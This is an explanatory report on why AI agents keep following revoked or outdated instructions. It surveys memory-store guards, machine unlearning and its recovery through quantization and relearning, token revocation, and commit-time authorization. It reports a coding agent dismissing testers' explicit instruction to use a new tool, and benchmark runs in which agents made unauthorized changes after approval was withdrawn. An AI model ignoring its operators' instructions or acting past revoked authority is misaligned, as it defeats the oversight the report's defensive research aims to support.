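Because some systems hide or never record revocations, Shen and colleagues built a guard that sits between the agent and the store. It first withholds any record that the store has marked as revoked. Then it compares the remaining records in pairs to find contradictions. For texts *x* and *y*, with *W*(*x*) the set of meaningful words in *x*, it calculates

|*W*(*x*) ∩ *W*(*y*)| / min(|*W*(*x*)|, |*W*(*y*)|).

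If the result is at least 0.45, the guard treats the texts as about the same subject. It then looks for a sign that they disagree, such as a pair of opposites, a different number of negations, or different quantities. "Deployments need 1 approval" and "Deployments need 2 approvals" meet both conditions, so the guard withholds the older one and reports why.

When records had no dates, an early version of the guard used their order in the search results to decide which was older, although that order reflects relevance. On one system, it withheld the current policy and kept the revoked one, which raised the rate of unsafe actions from 0% to 100%. The guard now keeps both records and reports a conflict if it can't date them.

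With policies loaded as plain prose, the guard prevented every unsafe action on mem0, where the store-level filter had let through 5 of 810 in one configuration and 24 in the other. On Zep, the guard reduced unsafe actions only from 364 to 315 of 810. Zep had split single policies into several records and revoked only some of them.

The guard also withheld 22 of the 132 current records (one in six) that the systems returned in the prose tests. Rules with different scopes could easily cause this. For example, "Live deployments need 2 approvals" and "Test deployments need 1 approval" can both be in force, but they share most of their words and contain different numbers. On cognee, unsafe actions rose slightly with the guard, from 44 to 53 of 810.

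### Letting the newest record win

Yadav's own system, MemStrata, avoids guessing from word overlap by breaking each statement into a subject, a relation and a value, such as "deployment, reviewers required, one". When a new statement has the same subject and relation but a different value, MemStrata retires the old one without using a language model to check whether the two conflict.

Yadav reports that MemStrata answered 95% to 100% of questions correctly on four sets of changing software facts, compared with 20% to 47% for ordinary similarity search. Without the replacement rule, its average accuracy fell from 99% to 33%. But the test sentences were identical except for the one value that changed. On messier prose, the step that breaks up statements worked only about 44% of the time.

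Deng and Sinchaisri (2026), in *Stale, Misattributed, or Late*, tested how labeling errors affect a memory store. The store gave every version of a fact the same label, or key, and returned only the newest. With correct keys, none of 1,200 prompts contained an outdated value, compared with 70.3% when the store ignored the keys. When the researchers left one update in five without the matching key, 37.0% of prompts contained an outdated value. When the store mistakenly merged unrelated facts at the same error rate, 22.5% of queries lost their current value, and nothing in the prompt showed that it was missing.

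Deng and Sinchaisri also tested realistic conversations in which language models had to create the keys. The models gave the old and new versions of a fact the same key in at most 2 of 32 cases. Identifiers on official policies would avoid most of this guesswork, but agents would still have to guess the keys for their own notes.

Even with perfect keys, the newest record isn't always the current one. In *When Old Facts Return*, Yadav (2026) tested MemStrata on 130 changes taken from software fixes. MemStrata answered 98.5% of questions correctly until the old statements were added again, as might happen if an agent reopened old documents. It treated them as new changes, and its accuracy fell to 10.8%. Similarly, an agent that opened an archived wiki page could bring back the one-reviewer rule.

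Yadav fixed this by never letting a retired value become current again, which restored accuracy to 97.7%. But if the head of engineering goes back to requiring one reviewer after a month of delays, the store will keep enforcing two. Yadav proves that no fixed rule can handle both cases using only the values and their order. The sequence is "one, two, one" either way, but the right answer is two if the agent reread an old page and one if the policy changed back. The store also needs information about whether someone with authority made a change.

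Sometimes nobody yet knows which record is right. *MoM* (2026) tested memory stores with two conflicting reports of an object's location and no indication of which was newer or more reliable. Graphiti kept both reports valid in only 10.7% of cases, so it usually favored one without evidence. If two managers issued conflicting approval rules, a store like this could hide the disagreement from the agent and anyone reading its answers.

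### What a wrong mark costs

A filter can do more harm than good if too many of its marks are wrong. Vinayaka (2026), in *When Should LLM Agents Forget?*, started with correct marks on a set of invented memories and replaced a growing share of them at random. GPT-4o-mini answered 62.3% of questions correctly when it received every memory without marks. The table gives the change from that baseline, in percentage points:

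| Marks that were correct | Removing outdated memories | Keeping them, with labels |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | +18.1 | +15.7 |
| 83.2% | +7.4 | +5.4 |
| 73.7% | +1.5 | −2.0 |
| 61.2% | −9.8 | −11.8 |

Wrongly removing current memories hurt accuracy more than wrongly keeping outdated ones. In a separate test with Claude Haiku 4.5, filtering improved accuracy by 18.0 points when the filter mistakenly kept some outdated memories, but by only 4.7 points when it mistakenly removed current ones at the same rate. Vinayaka therefore recommends keeping every memory, unlabelled, unless the operator has tested the filter on similar data.

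That advice is based on counting every wrong answer equally, which a company might not want to do because an unauthorised deployment can do far more harm than a delayed one. If the harness can't tell which approval rule is current, it could keep both in the context for ordinary questions but block deployments until a person confirms which one is current.

Many outdated memories are never marked as such because nobody announces the change. The benchmark *STALE* (2026) consists of such cases, where a later remark only implies that an earlier memory is out of date. The best model tested scored 55.2%, and most memory systems scored below 10%.

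Labelling both versions doesn't fully solve the problem. Vinayaka's results show that wrong labels also mislead the model. Even with correct labels, accuracy in one of Yadav's experiments was 84.6% when the context stated that the value "was A; is now B", compared with 95.4% when it contained only the current value. Accuracy also depends on how the store presents history. *Ground Truth First* (2026) reports 72 of 81 correct answers when the store returned old versions as separate records, and 79 of 81 when it put the history into ordinary prose.

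A model can pick the newest fact more accurately when it lists the candidates first. Reddy and Challaram (2026), in *Reliable Post-Retrieval Assembly for Agent Memory*, used facts numbered from oldest to newest. GPT-4o-mini got 67.2% right when it answered directly from the search results, and 76.0% when it first listed every matching fact with its number and then picked the newest. Having ordinary code make the final pick raised this only to 78.0%, so most of the improvement came from listing the candidates. The method showed no benefit on 45 questions about chat histories, where it got 26 right compared with 29 for answering directly.

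These results weaken the claim that software must always make the choice, but they don't weaken the case for using a correct revocation mark when one exists. The store can still provide the history through a separate search for questions about the past.

### Deleting records and starting again

Deleting the old record would make the filter unnecessary. In Shen and colleagues' tests with direct loading, langmem and cognee deleted it, and no agent acted unsafely. But an auditor can no longer consult a deleted rule, and an operator can't easily undo a mistake. Deletion is better when the content itself must be removed, as with personal data that someone has a legal right to have erased. Deng and Sinchaisri warn that retiring a record from search results doesn't satisfy an erasure request.

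Software also has to find the right record before deleting it. Yang (2026), in *Control-Plane Placement Shapes Forgetting*, gave memory systems 385 difficult cases in which they had to replace, release or erase information. Three systems that relied on fixed matching rules passed between 62.9% and 68.3% of them. Such systems passed at most 5% of the cases in which the same identifier was written differently, for example with different capitalization or separators. Having a language model interpret each command raised the overall score to between 91.7% and 93.2%.

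Deleting or filtering the old rule in the store leaves any copy already in the agent's context. Starting a fresh context removes that copy, but the new session may load the rule again unless the store filters it out. Restarting also interrupts unfinished work, and a summary meant to preserve that work could bring the old rule back. The harness could limit the disruption by logging which sessions received each record. When a rule changes, the operator would first mark the old record, then restart only the sessions that had received it.

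## Removing or replacing guidance learned in training

Agents may still follow an outdated practice they learned in training even after a company corrects every file, filters its memory store and restarts every session. Microsoft saw this when it was preparing to replace an old command-line tool that sets up new projects for SharePoint, its platform for company websites. According to Microsoft's *Why AI coding agents keep using deprecated CLIs and SDKs* (2026), a coding agent ignored the new tool and wrote the old command from its training. When the testers explicitly told it to use the new tool, the agent treated their instruction as imprecise and used the old one anyway.

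Microsoft blames the balance of the training text, since the web has ten years of tutorials and forum answers about the old tool and only a few announcements about the new one. A generic name makes things worse, because the model interprets a phrase like "the new SDK" as the old tool.

The post gives no failure rates, but Lin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Use a Cannon to Kill a Fly*, cite a study of GPT-3.5, a much older model, in which 37.4% of predicted function calls were deprecated. (A deprecated function still works, but the library's maintainers have replaced it and may remove it.)

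Some researchers want to remove outdated guidance from the weights. Others would keep anything likely to change out of the weights from the start and supply it when the model runs.

### Training a policy in or reading it at run time

OpenAI does both. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes how it trains safety policies into its reasoning models:

1. OpenAI trains a model to be helpful, without any safety data.
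2. It puts the relevant policy text in the system prompt, and the model writes answers whose reasoning refers to that text.
3. It deletes the policy text from these examples and trains the model on the rest, so the model learns to recall a policy that is no longer in its context.
4. Reinforcement learning then rewards good answers, using scores from another model that can read the policy.

A policy learned this way applies in every conversation without taking up room in the context or relying on application developers to include it. But if OpenAI changes the policy, the existing model keeps recalling the old version until OpenAI trains and releases a new model. More training also may not remove earlier behaviour. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, a 2026 follow-up, attributes some unsafe behaviour to the base model.

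OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two models that take a policy as input instead of learning a fixed one in training. Given a policy and a piece of content, they return a judgement with the reasoning behind it. A developer changes the policy by editing its text. OpenAI uses a similar internal tool and can update policies on live products faster than it could retrain a classifier. Anyone can download the models, so if OpenAI had trained one fixed policy into them, it couldn't have corrected the copies already on other people's machines.

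Reading the policy every time takes a lot of computation. In some launches, OpenAI has used as much as 16% of its total computing power on this kind of safety reasoning. It also reports that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples can still judge content more accurately than a model that reads the policy.

*LiSA* (2026) takes the separation further by leaving a safety filter's weights fixed and putting users' corrections into a memory of policies, which the operator refreshes periodically. In *BabelSafe* (2026), a filter that reads its rules at run time scored 0.97 out of 1 on basic queries for both its original rules and rules added later. Its developers had trained it on both sets, so the result shows that the new rules didn't disrupt the old ones, but it doesn't show that the filter can apply any rule it is given.

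A company's reviewer rule belongs outside the weights because it differs from one company to the next and the head of engineering may need to change it within the hour. But Microsoft's test shows that a run-time instruction can fail to override a strong habit. Microsoft advises tool makers to supply an instruction file that forbids the old command and gives the new one. Coding agents in Xu and Wu's experiments mostly obeyed such files, so a file may work better than the request that Microsoft's agent dismissed.

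Ordinary software can also correct a model's output. Lin and colleagues describe a tool that searches each piece of generated code for deprecated function names. When it finds one, it deletes that name and everything after it, inserts the current name and has the model continue. The user has to wait for the check, and the model may still give the new function the wrong inputs.

### Exact unlearning

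Most research on removing learned information from a model's weights started from privacy law, which gives people a right to have their data erased. In *Machine Unlearning*, Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019) defined success strictly. If a developer trains a model on a dataset *D* plus one person's data *d*, and then unlearns *d*, the distribution of models this process can produce must be identical to the distribution from training on *D* alone.

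The definition compares distributions because training is partly random. Two runs on the same data give different weights, so nobody can check for unlearning by comparing one model with another. Retraining from scratch without *d* meets the definition but may take far too much computation to do for every request.

Bourtoule and colleagues reduce the cost with a method called SISA, for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated:

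1. The developer splits the data into *S* shards and trains a separate model on each, with no exchange between them.
2. Within a shard, the data arrives in slices, and the developer saves the model before adding each new slice.
3. To answer a question, the models vote.
4. To delete an item, the developer finds its shard, goes back to the version saved before the item's slice, and retrains from there without the item.

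Several deletions may fall in the same shard. If each of *K* deletions is equally likely to fall in any shard, a given shard escapes them all with probability (1 − 1/*S*)<sup>*K*</sup>, so the expected number to retrain is

*S*(1 − (1 − 1/*S*)<sup>*K*</sup>).

With 20 shards and 10 deletions, the expected number of shards to retrain is 20 × (1 − 0.95<sup>10</sup>), or about 8, so the developer retrains on roughly 40% of the data. With 60 deletions, the number rises to about 19, and sharding avoids almost no retraining. This fits the paper's finding that the benefit of sharding disappears at about three deletions per shard.

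Each model also trains on less data, which can make it less accurate. On a simple task with shopping records, using 20 shards of 50 slices each made unlearning 4.63 times faster and lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points. On ImageNet, a large set of photographs in 1,000 categories, unlearning was only 1.36 times faster, and top-five accuracy (how often the correct answer is among the top five guesses) fell by 19.45 points. In another test with ten shards, starting from an already trained model reduced the drop in accuracy to under one point, but the guarantee then covers only the data added afterwards.

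Recent work still uses SISA for image classifiers, as in *Machine Unlearning for Class Removal through SISA-based Deep Neural Network Architectures* (2026). SISA is poorly suited to removing an outdated practice. Thousands of web pages describe the old SharePoint command, and if they are spread at random they will be in all 20 shards, whereas one person's record sits in a single shard. SISA could still help a developer who knows in advance which guidance may change. Bourtoule and colleagues show that grouping the data most likely to be deleted into small shards reduces the amount of retraining, and a developer could do the same with every training example based on a particular policy.

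### Approximate unlearning

For large language models, researchers mostly give up the exact guarantee and adjust the trained model. They collect a forget set of examples to remove and a retain set of examples to keep, then try to make the model behave like one trained only on the retain set.

Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training. If *π<sub>θ</sub>*(*y*|*x*) is the probability that the model gives answer *y* to prompt *x*, the method minimises the average over the forget set of

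log *π<sub>θ</sub>*(*y*|*x*).

This quantity has no lower limit, so training keeps lowering it even after the model has stopped giving the answer. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, found that the model's general usefulness quickly fell to zero and its output turned to gibberish.

Their alternative, negative preference optimization (NPO), compares the model with a frozen copy of the original, *π*<sub>ref</sub>. It minimises the average of

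(2/*β*) log(1 + *r*<sup>*β*</sup>), where *r* = *π<sub>θ</sub>*(*y*|*x*) / *π*<sub>ref</sub>(*y*|*x*).

The setting *β* controls how quickly an example's effect on training fades as its answer becomes less likely. Each example has a weight of 2*r*<sup>*β*</sup>/(1 + *r*<sup>*β*</sup>). With *β* = 1, the weight falls from 1 at the start to about 0.02 once the answer has become a hundred times less likely, so the example has little further effect. As *β* approaches zero, NPO becomes gradient ascent. Developers usually combine either method with ordinary training on the retain set. For gradient ascent, this combination is called gradient difference.

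Representation steering changes the model's internal activations instead of its answers. A common version, representation misdirection, minimises

‖*h<sub>θ</sub>*(*x*<sub>f</sub>) − *c***u**‖² + *α*‖*h<sub>θ</sub>*(*x*<sub>r</sub>) − *h*<sub>ref</sub>(*x*<sub>r</sub>)‖²,

where *h* is the activation at a chosen layer, *x*<sub>f</sub> is text to forget, *x*<sub>r</sub> is text to retain, **u** is a random direction, *c* sets how far to push and *α* balances the two goals. The first part scrambles the activations for the unwanted subject, and the second holds everything else in place.

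All these methods specify what the model should stop doing, but not what it should do instead. *ReLearn* (2025) compared the most likely next words before and after unlearning. If the original model had several plausible answers and the top one was suppressed, the second most likely answer took its place, and that could be just as sensitive. If the model had only one plausible answer, its output after unlearning was close to random. A model that unlearns the one-reviewer rule might therefore call for two reviewers, or none.

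### Editing a fact

Fact editing specifies the new answer. Lin and colleagues summarise the main methods, including ROME, which first runs tests to find a middle layer where the model seems to store the fact. It treats that layer's weight matrix *W* as a lookup table that turns a key (the activation for a subject) into a value (what the model recalls about it). ROME then looks for a new matrix *W′* that changes the existing entries as little as possible, subject to

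*W′k*\* = *v*\*,

where *k*\* is the key for the subject and *v*\* is a value that produces the new answer. The solution adds a very simple matrix to *W*, one of rank one, which mostly affects inputs similar to *k*\*. MEMIT spreads the change over several layers.

Editing a fact in a model often leaves the fact's consequences unchanged, because the edit changes the value for one key and does not update other facts that depend on it. Suppose a model has learned that one reviewer must approve a deployment, and separately that a team of two engineers can release its own code, since one writes it and the other reviews it. After an edit raises the requirement to two reviewers, the model may state the new rule correctly but still answer that the team of two can release alone, because that belief has a separate key and keeps its old value. A model that writes out the new rule before answering is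 more likely to detect the conflict, because the rule is then in its context.

### Removing outdated functions from code models

Deprecated functions are the closest well-studied case to a revoked instruction. Each was correct until its maintainers replaced it, and the model learned the old version from many examples. Liu, He and colleagues (2026), in *What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned*, tested eight unlearning methods on three small code models. They used 145 pairs of old and new functions from eight Python libraries, and kept only the prompts for which a model produced the old function. They also tested AdaLoRA-L, an editing method by Lin and colleagues that trains only the layers most specific to a given function.

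These are some of the results for Qwen2.5-Coder:

| Method | Used the old function | Used its replacement | Unrelated calls left unchanged | Passed a general coding test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.5% | 19.6% | – | 51.8% |
| Gradient ascent | 2.1% | 3.9% | 53.4% | 42.7% |
| NPO | 13.1% | 27.4% | 91.6% | 53.1% |
| Gradient difference | 5.4% | 35.3% | 95.2% | 51.2% |
| Editing (AdaLoRA-L) | 0.8% | 88.0% | 43.0% | 4.3% |

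Editing replaced the old functions most reliably, but it left the three models hardly able to program. Their scores on the general coding test fell by an average of 89.57%. Lin and colleagues had designed AdaLoRA-L to limit such damage, and in their own tests it preserved unrelated behaviour much better than the method it was based on. Liu and colleagues suspect that the harm comes from repeating the edit on a large scale.

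Gradient difference did best overall, but much less well on functions deprecated after the model's training data ended. StarCoder2 still used these in 16.01% of cases, compared with 3.47% for functions deprecated earlier. For DeepSeek-Coder, the figures were 12.22% and 1.67%. The later groups contained only three and seven functions, so the exact sizes of the gaps are uncertain. The training data probably included some code with replacements for the functions deprecated earlier, which likely explains the difference. The same reasoning applies to any rule revoked after training, since it was still in force in everything the model read.

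Tran, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Knowledge Alignment in Code LLMs*, show how far suppression is from replacement. One unlearning method cut StarCoder2's use of old functions from 57.4% to 11.7%, but use of the right replacement rose only from 7.2% to 18.6%. In the remaining 69.7% of cases the model used neither. Tran and colleagues then added a second objective that rewards the model for preferring the new code *y*<sup>+</sup> to the old code *y*<sup>−</sup>:

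−log *σ*(mean log *P*(*y*<sup>+</sup>) − mean log *P*(*y*<sup>−</sup>)),

where each mean is taken over the tokens in that piece of code, and *σ* squeezes the difference into a number between 0 and 1. Use of the old functions fell further, to 4.2%, and use of the replacements rose to 51.6%.

Liu and colleagues object to training towards a single replacement, because a piece of code often has several valid completions. For instructions, either position can make sense, depending on whether a new rule replaces the old one. If a two-reviewer rule supersedes a one-reviewer rule, the training should promote the two-reviewer rule, since it is the only right replacement. But if a company withdraws a rule without replacing it, promoting any particular answer would amount to inventing a policy.

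Either way, training takes much longer than editing a file. Gradient difference took an average of 8.26 hours on a single graphics processor for these models, which have at most three billion parameters. For a model in commercial use, the exposure window would also include testing, release and the time customers take to switch.

### Checking whether a model has forgotten

The benchmark *TOFU* (Task of Fictitious Unlearning, 2024) made the strict definition testable for language models. GPT-4 invented 200 authors, with 20 questions and answers about each. Researchers train a model on all of them, make it unlearn 1%, 5% or 10% of the authors, and compare it with a reference model never trained on those authors. A statistical test assesses whether the two models' responses could come from the same distribution. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls TOFU the "de facto testbed" for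 the field.

On the TOFU benchmark, negative preference optimization (NPO) was the first method to give reasonable results when forgetting half the data, while earlier methods struggled to forget a tenth. *Towards Robust and Parameter-Efficient Knowledge Unlearning for LLMs* (2024) points out that outside a benchmark, there is usually no reference model trained without the data to be forgotten. A developer who could train one could release that model instead.

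A model can also pass such a test and still contain what it was supposed to forget. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, found that the material could come back after quantization, which rounds a model's weights to fewer digits so that it runs on cheaper hardware. Models unlearned with methods that try to preserve usefulness kept an average of 21% of the target knowledge at full precision and 83% after rounding to four bits.

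The explanation is simple arithmetic. Rounding to *N* bits moves each weight to the nearest multiple of

Δ = max|*w*| / 2<sup>*N*−1</sup>.

Rounding a model's weights to four bits can erase the changes made by unlearning, because unlearning methods deliberately keep those changes small to avoid damaging the model. If the largest weight in a group is 1, four-bit rounding uses steps of 0.125. If unlearning changes a weight from 0.30 to 0.29, both values round to 0.25 and the change disappears. With eight bits, the steps are about 0.008, so the two values stay distinct.

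Researchers have since found ways to make unlearning survive rounding. Abitante, Pasquali and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation*, freeze the original weights and concentrate the change in small added matrices, which makes the change large enough to survive rounding. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction*, change only the layers most important for forgetting.

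The remedies work better on some texts than on others. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) tested its method on news articles and novels. After four-bit rounding, the score for knowledge of the forgotten novels fell by 5.4 points, to 25.5 out of 100, but the score for the forgotten news articles rose by 9.4 points, to 28.8.

Further training is a harder test. *RepSelect* (2026) unlearned hazardous biology from an eight-billion-parameter Llama model and then tried several ways to recover it. Rounding the weights, or training on harmless biology pages and unrelated encyclopedia text, raised the probability of the forgotten answers by at most 0.1 points. Training on examples picked for relearning was the most effective attack on every method compared. Harmless text can cause more recovery after other methods, and *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) attributes this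 kind of recovery more to the text's sentence structure than to its subject.

Any model can learn a fact through training, so recovering a fact this way doesn't prove that the unlearned model still had it. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026) therefore gives the same training to the unlearned model and to a reference model that never had the material, and compares how much each one changes. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (2026) tests 20 measures of unlearning by applying them to 150 unlearned models, before and after rounding and retraining.

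These tests matter even to a company that nobody is attacking, because companies round models' weights to save money and fine-tune models on their own records. If those records include three years of deployments with one approval each, fine-tuning could teach the model the old rule again.

### What it would mean to unlearn an instruction

Most of this research is about removing data or facts, and the strict definition of unlearning fits an instruction poorly. A model that perfectly unlearned the one-reviewer rule would behave as if nobody had ever taught it a rule about reviewers, so it would not require two reviewers.

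The company wants the agent to stop acting on the old rule, but it may not be desirable for the agent to forget it. An agent that still knows the rule can recognise an outdated note and warn a colleague who still follows the rule.

Those two kinds of change may require different methods. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) compares removing dangerous knowledge with removing toxic language. It cites earlier work in which a common training method made a model less toxic by teaching it to bypass the internal features that promoted toxic language, while leaving those features largely intact. For a revoked instruction, a reliable bypass might be enough, although later training could undo it.

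There is some evidence that unlearning can remove a behaviour. *Behavioral Couplings* (2026) used NPO, an unlearning method, with 1,000 examples to suppress one behaviour a model had learned, then trained the model further on a different one. In each of three versions of the experiment, the suppressed behaviour appeared in none of 100 responses, while the other appeared in at least 98. But the researchers had trained the suppressed behaviour into the model themselves, so they knew which examples to use, which they would not know for a habit the model had picked up from thousands of unrelated web pages.

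Even completely removing an old rule from an agent's weights wouldn't stop the agent from following it if the rule appeared in its context. Unlearning affects what a model can recall, but the model can still follow instructions it reads. If CLAUDE.md still allows one reviewer, the agent will read that rule again at the start of every session.

The surrounding text can have the same effect without stating any rule. Before unlearning, the four models that Tran and colleagues tested used deprecated functions in 22.7% to 63.0% of cases when the surrounding code was mostly outdated, but in only 4.9% to 10.8% when it was up to date. (Part of the gap arises because they moved some of the models' failures on up-to-date code into the outdated set.) A repository full of old code, or a log full of deployments with one approval, gives the agent a pattern to continue. A company that uses unlearning therefore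 still has to correct its files and notes, and after that, a clear run-time rule may make the unlearning unnecessary.

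## Checking authority at the moment of action

If the deployment service counts reviewers itself, it will refuse a deployment with one approval even if the agent is still working from a rule that requires only one. Many security engineers like this approach because the company has to keep the rule current only in the service that carries out the action, not in every copy an agent might hold. It also works when someone withdraws an approval a second before the agent acts on it, which no correction to the agent can handle.

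### Revocable access through a go-between

Designers of operating systems worked on a similar problem in the 1970s. Redell (1974), in *Naming and Protection in Extendible Operating Systems*, studied capabilities, unforgeable references that name an object, such as a file, and permit their holder to use it in certain ways. Programs could copy capabilities and pass them on freely. If program A gave program B a capability and later stopped trusting B, A could issue a weaker one, but B could keep using the original, and so could every program that had received a copy from B.

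One remedy was a go-between program. A keeps the capability for the file and gives B permission to call the go-between, which uses A's capability on B's behalf. To revoke B's access, A disables the go-between. All of B's copies of the permission lead to it, so they all stop working at once, and A doesn't have to find them. Running a separate program for every access was slow, so Redell looked for faster versions in which the system itself follows a link to the real capability.

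These links can form a chain. If B passes its access on to C through a new link, B can cut off C without affecting anyone else, and A can cut off both. A parent agent could give a subagent access to the deployment tool in the same way. But whoever grants access has to make it revocable from the start. Redell recommended doing this whenever there was any doubt about the recipient. Revocation can't undo what the recipient has already done.

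### Access tokens that outlive their revocation

Many online services instead use access tokens under OAuth 2.0, a standard that lets one program act on a user's behalf in another. *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) describes two designs. A self-contained token holds everything the service needs to decide what the bearer may do, so the service never contacts the issuer. Such a token keeps working until it expires unless the issuer has some other way to notify the service. The other kind of token only refers to a record kept by the issuer, which the service looks up on every request. Cancelling the record stops the token at the next request, much as disabling Redell's go-between does.

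Issuers often make self-contained tokens short-lived and supply a longer-lived refresh token for obtaining new ones. Revoking the refresh token stops renewals but may leave the current access token usable. Insinuator's *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID* (2026) describes this in Microsoft's login service for companies. When an administrator disables an account and revokes its refresh tokens, an attacker who already has an access token can keep using it for up to 90 minutes.

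In September 2025 the OpenID Foundation (2025), which maintains standards for online identity, approved three specifications for notifying services of such changes. It reported that Apple, IBM and Okta were among the companies already using the protocols. One of the specifications, *OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0* (Cappalli and Tulshibagwale, 2025), defines the messages. A "session revoked" message ends a session, and a "token claims change" message updates a detail in a token, such as the holder's role. A message can include both the time of the revocation and the time it was sent, which are 168 seconds apart in the specification's example. The service can then check for anything the holder did in between.

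Microsoft runs a system of this kind. Services such as its email and chat products subscribe to events from the login service, and after a revocation they tell the user's program to get a new token. Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation* explains that tokens in these sessions can last up to 28 hours, because Microsoft relies on events to end access sooner. In an early announcement, Microsoft warned that an event could take up to 15 minutes to arrive. A service that missed an event might accept a revoked token for more than a day. Caches with a long time to live have the same weakness when a notice is lost.

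A token mainly establishes who is acting and in what role. Even if the token is current, the deployment service can't use it to check whether a second reviewer has approved this release.

### The gap between the check and the action

Suppose the agent confirms at 11:58 that its release has the required approvals, a reviewer withdraws approval at 11:59, and the agent deploys at noon. The check was correct at the time. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use failure, and agents are prone to it because they may plan, run tests and delegate work between reading an approval and acting on it.

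*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) collects 17 fixed security advisories from three agent products, Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code. In five of them, an approval stayed in force after the facts behind it changed. For instance, a user approved a script, someone rewrote it, and the agent ran the new version. In the case closest to the reviewer rule, an OpenClaw action was waiting in a queue when the operator tightened the policy, and it ran anyway. The fix checks the policy when the action leaves the queue, which is still slightly before it runs.

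In the other 12 advisories, nothing had changed, but the approval didn't cover what the agent executed, as when the approval screen left out some of a command's arguments. Thirteen of the 17 advisories concern OpenClaw, so they show that these failures happen in real products but not how common they are across the industry. Ordinary software has had the same problem. In 2024, the build system Jenkins fixed a fault that let users rerun a script after its approval had been revoked.

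### Five parts of one justification

Santos-Grueiro's remedy is commit-time authorization. The service makes a change only if a complete justification for that exact change is valid at the moment of making it. A justification has up to five parts:

| Part | What the service checks | In the deployment example |
|---|---|---|
| Live grant | Permission for this exact action still stands | The reviewer has not withdrawn |
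| Current premises | The facts behind the permission still hold | The code is the version the reviewer saw |
| Ready dependencies | Everything that must come first has finished | The tests are complete |
| Exact-effect binding | The request matches the permitted action | It names the same code and the same live system |
| Eligible path | The agent may still act by this route | Nobody has cancelled this branch of the task |

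The grant and the binding must always be present, and the company's policy determines which of the other parts an action needs. In one test, Santos-Grueiro added a required review to a policy for publishing code. The service then refused the old justification and accepted a new one that included the review, even though the program that evaluates justifications had not changed. A company could change from one required reviewer to two in the same way.

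The process, which Santos-Grueiro built into a program called CommitGate, goes as follows:

1. The agent proposes an action and lists the justifications it might rely on. It can name them but can't create or alter the evidence.
2. Trusted software collects signed statements from whoever is responsible for each fact, such as the approval service and the code repository.
3. CommitGate looks for one justification in which every required part is valid.
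4. The service checks again as part of the write itself, in a single indivisible operation, so that no revocation can fall between the check and the change.

The last step matters because someone can still withdraw an approval between the check and the write. In a test with separate approval and ticket services, rechecking both caught approvals withdrawn before the recheck but missed every one withdrawn after it.

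### Two approvals that can't be combined

Requiring all the parts to come from one justification prevents a subtle error. In Santos-Grueiro's example, an agent wants to update a support ticket. Someone gives approval 3 when the ticket is at version 7. The ticket then changes to version 8, and someone gives approval 4 for the new version but later revokes it. Nobody revokes approval 3.

| | Approval 3 | Approval 4 |
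|---|---|---|
| Ticket version it was given for | 7 | 8 |
| Is the approval still live? | Yes | No |
| Is that version current? | No | Yes |

A service that checks each requirement separately will allow the update, because it will find an approval that still stands (3) and a current version (the one attached to 4). Every statement it relies on is genuine and up to date. But the only person who approved version 8 has withdrawn that approval, and the person whose approval still stands never saw version 8.

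In symbols, the faulty check accepts an action if

∀*k* ∃*J*: part *k* of justification *J* is valid,

while commit-time authorization requires

∃*J* ∀*k*: part *k* of justification *J* is valid.

CommitGate enforces the stricter condition by labeling each signed statement with the justification it belongs to. It rejects a mixture of statements from approvals 3 and 4 because their labels differ. If approval 4 were still live, its justification would be enough, and the outdated approval 3 would do no harm.

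Santos-Grueiro found this error only in constructed cases, not in the 17 advisories. But it could plausibly arise under a two-reviewer rule if a service counted one approval of an early draft and one approval of the final code as two approvals of the release.

### When one service approves and another acts

An indivisible check is straightforward when one database holds both the approvals and the thing being changed. If the two belong to different services, the approval service can issue a reservation, a short-lived, single-use permit for one exact action. The deployment service uses up the permit in the same operation as the write.

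A reservation is a small self-contained token, so it can outlive a revocation. If it lasts for a time *τ*, and each service's clock is within *ε* of the true time, the deployment service can use it no later than

*τ* + 2*ε*

after its issue. Anyone who revokes the approval during that time may be too late. A shorter reservation narrows the window but blocks more legitimate work. On a desktop computer with 16 workers sharing one program, almost no permitted action finished within a tenth of a second, and about 99% did within one second. With a separate program for each worker, on cloud machines, about 96% finished within a tenth of a second and nearly all within 0.3 seconds. Either way, the exposure is much shorter than the 90 minutes of an ordinary token.

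Binding each permit to a version also limits simultaneous work. When 16 workers tried to change the same item at once, only one succeeded, because its change made the version in the other 15 permits out of date.

CommitGate adds little delay. Compared with a simpler program that applied the same policy, it added 0.17 to 0.63 milliseconds to the initial check and, on average, less than a millisecond to the whole process, which took 47 to 57 milliseconds including the write. A service that makes no check would be faster than either, but few users would notice the difference because a language model usually takes seconds to produce each response.

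### What agents did when their authority changed

Santos-Grueiro also tested how agents behave without this protection. In 18 tasks, an agent read records, prepared a change and made it. Its instructions allowed the change only while the approval, and the conditions behind it, still held. Partway through, the owner withdrew the approval or altered one of the conditions. The agent received either no signal, a factual notice when it finished preparing, or a tool for checking the current status. Each task had two versions, which differed in what the owner withdrew or altered, so each model had 36 runs for each of these three setups.

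The table gives the number of runs, out of 36, in which the agent completed the task through an unauthorized change:

| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool | Status-tool runs in which the agent checked after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 | 1 | 2 | 34 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 | 0 | 22 | 12 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 | 10 | 32 | 6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 | 15 | 26 | 0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 | 13 of 27 |

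Fable's totals are lower because Anthropic's service refused many of its runs under a cybersecurity filter that also catches harmless security work. The runs Fable answered may not be typical of the refused ones.

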